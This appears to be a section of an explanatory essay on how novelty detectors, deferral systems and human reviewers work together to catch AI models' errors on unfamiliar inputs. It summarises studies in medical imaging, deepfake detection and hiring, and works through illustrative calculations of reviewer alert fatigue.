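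A score from a real novelty detector may work better. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested health models on unsuitable inputs. One skin-disease classifier, for example, labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The researchers then converted a detector's output into a confidence score for users. Participants relied on results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. However, the detectors were right more than 95% of the time in most tests, many of which used inputs as obviously wrong as faces. The study shows that people will act on a novelty score, but they might also act on one that is often wrong.

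Specialists may be less willing to act on a detector's warning. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One alert flagged X-rays that resembled children's as unlike the training data. All four other physicians wanted this alert, but only one radiologist did. Four participants said they disregarded the AI's answer because of the alert, while another called an AI that makes excuses for itself "more of a nuisance than anything".

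A follow-up with 33 radiologists tested only alerts for very high or low confidence, and these alerts did not improve the radiologists' accuracy. Radensky and colleagues also describe an experiment by Suresh and colleagues in which information about a model's training data made people less likely to follow the model's wrong advice on abnormal images. It did not make them more accurate, since they still had to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

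An organisation can also warn people about AI errors in general. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which these warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases in their own decisions. Such warnings require no detector, but they don't help a reviewer find the exceptional cases.

### A system that defers cases to a person

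In deferral, the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Ideally, it would defer an input *x* when

P(model wrong | *x*) > P(person wrong | *x*) + *c*

where *c* is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as an error. If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong about a mole, a dermatologist has a 5% chance, and *c* is 2%, the system should defer. But the system has to estimate the first probability. A classifier that confidently labels eczema as basal cell carcinoma might estimate a 1% chance of error when it is certain to be wrong, and the rule would then keep the case from the dermatologist.

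Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compare two ways of making this decision. In learned deferral, the classifier has an extra output that means "defer". One of the training losses they tested is

*L* = −log *q*(*y*) − β log *q*(defer)

where *q*(*y*) is the probability the network gives to the correct label, *q*(defer) is the probability it gives to deferring, and β is a constant that engineers choose. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the true probabilities of the labels and to β. The network then defers whenever no label has a probability above β. With β = 0.8, for example, it defers if it is less than 80% sure. Training teaches the network these probabilities only for inputs like those in the training data, so it may not defer on a novel input.

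The alternative is to measure the classifier's uncertainty and defer to a person when it exceeds a threshold. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with a softmax probability *s*, one measure is 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which gives 0.2 when *s* is 0.9 and 0.9 when *s* is 0.55. Other measures are based on how much the answers vary across several versions of the network.

#### Deferral on noisy and blurred eye images

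Wundram and Baumgartner tested both approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good system defers the images it would get wrong, so its accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more.

The two learned systems failed this test even on ordinary images. As each system deferred more images, its accuracy on the rest rose at first but then began to fall, at about 15% deferred for one system and about 40% for the other. One system had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could diagnose them. Three of the five uncertainty measures worked as intended, including SWAG, which samples different versions of a network from the settings it passed through during training.

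The researchers then added noise or blur to the test images. Blur made little difference, but with noise, one of the learned systems consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong. Only SWAG and one other uncertainty measure still worked as intended, and the latter produced values so small that an operator would struggle to set a threshold. Uncertainty measures therefore seem more robust than learned deferral, though this depends on the measure.

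None of the models could acceptably diagnose photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on them. A clinic with such a camera would need to notice that the model had become useless and stop using the model until engineers fixed it. Testing images in batches suits that task better than deciding image by image. The study measured the model's accuracy only on the images it did not defer. No doctors diagnosed the deferred images, so the study doesn't show how accurate doctors and the model would be together.

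Learned deferral may not always be so fragile. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports a newer method whose performance held up across various datasets and corruptions. It deferred from one model to another, so the results don't measure how well it would work with a human expert.

#### Adding a novelty detector

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) explain that a router, which assigns each case to a person or a model, tends to fail on novel inputs. It learns from past cases which of the two does better, and few past cases resemble the novel ones. They therefore check each input with a separate novelty detector and send anything unfamiliar to a person, regardless of the router's assignment. One of their detectors, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the training data and treats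 everything outside it as novel. Adding a detector made the combined system more robust when the mix of cases changed.

The remedy assumes that people do better than the model on unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which people outperformed an algorithm at pricing quotes with unusual features, and the 2019 skin-lesion competition also supports this assumption. But people have no advantage over a model in classifying a fragment of bacterial DNA or a photograph too blurred to show anything. A near-OOD input, such as a skin disease that resembles a familiar one, could also pass both the detector and the router.

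Deferral systems also have to estimate how reliable the person is, which can change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that bases the decision to defer partly on the accuracy of the expert's recent answers. It could, for example, send fewer cases to a reviewer who is getting tired. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection, it adapted better to changes in reliability than earlier methods did. But recent answers are mostly about ordinary cases, and a reviewer who is accurate on ordinary moles may still not recognise a rare disease.

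### A person and a model both judging each case

In many workplaces, a person sees the model's answer and then gives their own. This should help most on novel inputs, where the model is less accurate and a person may know better. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this idea with three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release (the ICPSR data), whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (the COMPAS data), and what a person's profession was, based on a short biography.

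The researchers created novel cases by withholding part of the data from training. They trained the defendant models only on people aged at least 25 or 26 and used younger defendants as the novel cases. They trained the biography model on longer texts and used shorter ones as the novel cases. In each task, 1,296 participants each judged ten novel cases and ten cases similar to the training data. The table gives the accuracy of people and models working separately.

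| Task | People, ordinary cases | Model, ordinary cases | People, novel cases | Model, novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On ordinary cases, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On novel cases, they came closer but still did not significantly beat it. In both tasks with defendants, people and models both lost accuracy, and the gap narrowed because the models lost more. People therefore had no special skill with younger defendants.

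When the model for release violations was wrong, participants agreed with it less often on novel cases than on ordinary ones. The same was true of participants who never saw the model's answers, so the difference isn't evidence that people recognised its advice as wrong. The judgements of those who never saw the answers must have differed from the model's more often on novel cases. For professions, people who saw the model's answers were as likely to accept a wrong answer on a novel case as on an ordinary one.

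The participants were online workers, not judges or probation officers, and the models were simple linear ones. A 22-year-old defendant is also only mildly novel, and few people would find one strange. The study is good evidence that a drop in the model's accuracy is not enough for a person and the model together to do better than the model alone. It is weaker evidence about cases that a person would recognise as unusual.

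#### Wrong advice about deepfakes

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a kind of novelty that people handled better than a model did. Participants judged whether short videos were genuine or deepfakes (videos altered by neural networks), and could change their answers after seeing the prediction of the model, which had won a large competition. On 50 videos like those in the model's training data, the recruited participants were right 66% of the time alone and 73% with the model's help. The model was right on 80% of these videos, so the typical participant would have done better by always following it.

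Averaging many people's answers gave a better result. The average answer of volunteers who found the website themselves was right on 80% of the videos, as was the model, and both were wrong on only two. This is the overlap expected, on average, if two observers are each wrong on 10 of 50 videos and their errors are independent. Combining their answers could therefore help, and averaged answers from people who had seen the model's verdict outperformed both the unaided average and the model.

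Groh and colleagues also showed participants deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The method used to make them probably differed from the face-swapping in the model's training videos, and the model gave the Kim video only a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin video 8%. Unlike the model, people could consider whether these leaders speak English or would say such things. After the recruited participants saw the model's prediction, their share of correct answers fell from 56% to 34% for the Kim video and from 70% to 55% for the Putin video.

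Advice can therefore do more harm on each novel case than good on each ordinary one. It raised accuracy by seven points on the 50 ordinary videos and lowered it by an average of 18.5 points on the two novel ones. At those rates, the advice would lower overall accuracy if more than about 27% of videos were novel, though two videos are too few for a dependable figure. Novel inputs are usually much rarer than that, so the advice would still raise average accuracy, but it would make the person less accurate on the novel inputs they are there to catch.

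#### Why combinations often disappoint

These results fit a wider pattern. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of the articles. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who study safety-critical work, also warns that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

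One cause is that people misjudge how much an AI's answer adds to what they already know. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, and either the radiologist's reading or the AI's alone would raise the odds to 4 to 1. Together, they raise the odds to 16 to 1 if they are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if both depend entirely on the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

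People were also too confident in their own judgement in the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In a 2025 interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Moehring said that this overconfidence explained most of participants' poor use of the AI. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

The best policy in the fact-checking experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about. This makes sense for ordinary cases, but no person would review a confident error on a novel input. Under this policy, the Kim and Putin videos would have passed as genuine. A system that automates confident cases therefore needs a separate check for novelty, and a check based on softmax confidence would be of little use.

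McLaughlin and Spiess had more success with selective advice. Participants in their experiment made 25 hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would change people's minds only when they were uncertain. People who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. The researchers also argue for withholding recommendations when people know better. To apply this to novelty, a system would hide the model's answer when a detector flags an input, so that a doctor could look at the rash before reading "basal cell carcinoma". The hiring experiment did not test this approach, which would work only for inputs the detector catches.

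### Training a detector on human responses

Human perception can also contribute during training, before the system meets any novel input. In *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) collected 211,074 human reaction times and used them to train a network for open set recognition, the task of classifying familiar categories while rejecting unfamiliar ones.

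Online participants saw five example photographs from one category above a row of five others. They had to find the first photograph in the lower row that belonged to the same category, or say there was none. The time they took measured how hard the matching photograph was to recognise. Several people answered each question, and the researchers averaged the times for each image. After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had average times for 12,428 of the 33,548 training images.

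The network had five classifiers at different depths and could stop at an early one if the image was easy. The depth at which it stopped served as its reaction time. During training, Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss when this reaction time did not match the human one, so images that people found hard should also take the network longer. The new loss improved accuracy by 9.81% on test images of known categories and by 33.18% on images of unknown categories. The network also beat ten other open set methods on several measures.

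The researchers kept the unknown categories for the test, so people never responded to them. The response times therefore show which familiar images are hard to recognise, and the network got better at detecting novelty by learning the familiar categories better. This approach avoids a weakness of training on sample outliers, which works best for novel inputs similar to the samples. But the response times are noisy, because a photograph at the right-hand end of the row takes longer to reach. Random ordering should average this out over many images.

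A detector trained to respond as people do might also start to miss the same inputs that people miss. Suppose a detector catches 70% of novel inputs, a human reviewer catches 60%, and their misses are uncorrelated. Together they would catch 88%. If the training raised the detector's hit rate to 75% but also raised the correlation between their misses to 0.5, together they would catch 79%. Huang and colleagues measured only the network, so it is unknown whether this happens. An organisation that plans to use a detector alongside a person should test the two together instead of choosing the detector with the best score.

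### How many flags a reviewer can check

In most of these arrangements, someone has to review the flagged cases, including the false alarms. If a clinic handles 1,000 cases a day, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 50 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

No one seems to have established how many such flags a person can check before their attention falls. Radensky and colleagues mention alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after seeing too many, as a known problem in health care, but they did not measure it. Groh and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy as people judged more videos, although most of the recruited participants saw only 20. With each video, however, participants became about 0.9% more likely to answer "deepfake", so by the end they were catching more deepfakes but also wrongly rejecting more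 genuine videos. Half of those videos were fake. In a queue where almost every flag is false, the low-prevalence effect would probably make reviewers more likely to dismiss flags instead.

If the reviewer's attention does fall, a more sensitive detector can result in fewer novel inputs being caught. The table continues the clinic example with a detector that has a 70% hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its hit rates at other thresholds are calculated using the bell-curve assumption, and the reviewer's figures are invented to illustrate a steady decline.

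| False alarms per day | Novel inputs the detector flags | Flagged novel inputs the reviewer recognises | Novel inputs caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 90% | 39% |
| 20 | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| 50 | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 100 | 81% | 40% | 33% |

Here the clinic does best with about 20 false alarms a day. Raising the number to 100 would let the detector flag far more novel inputs, but the reviewer would dismiss most of them. The best threshold depends on how quickly the reviewer's performance declines as false alarms increase, which differs between people and tasks. A clinic could estimate the decline by varying the number of flags per day, inserting known unusual cases among them, and recording how many of those cases the reviewer recognises.

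Reviewers who also see the unflagged cases face a different risk, which is inattention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters who review résumés with AI help have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can make the combined results worse. This could apply to novelty detectors too, since a reviewer who learns that the detector catches most novel inputs may look less carefully at the cases it passes. If the reviewer's hit rate on those cases fell from 60% to 20%, the pair in the first example would catch 76% of novel inputs instead of 88%, even if their misses were independent.
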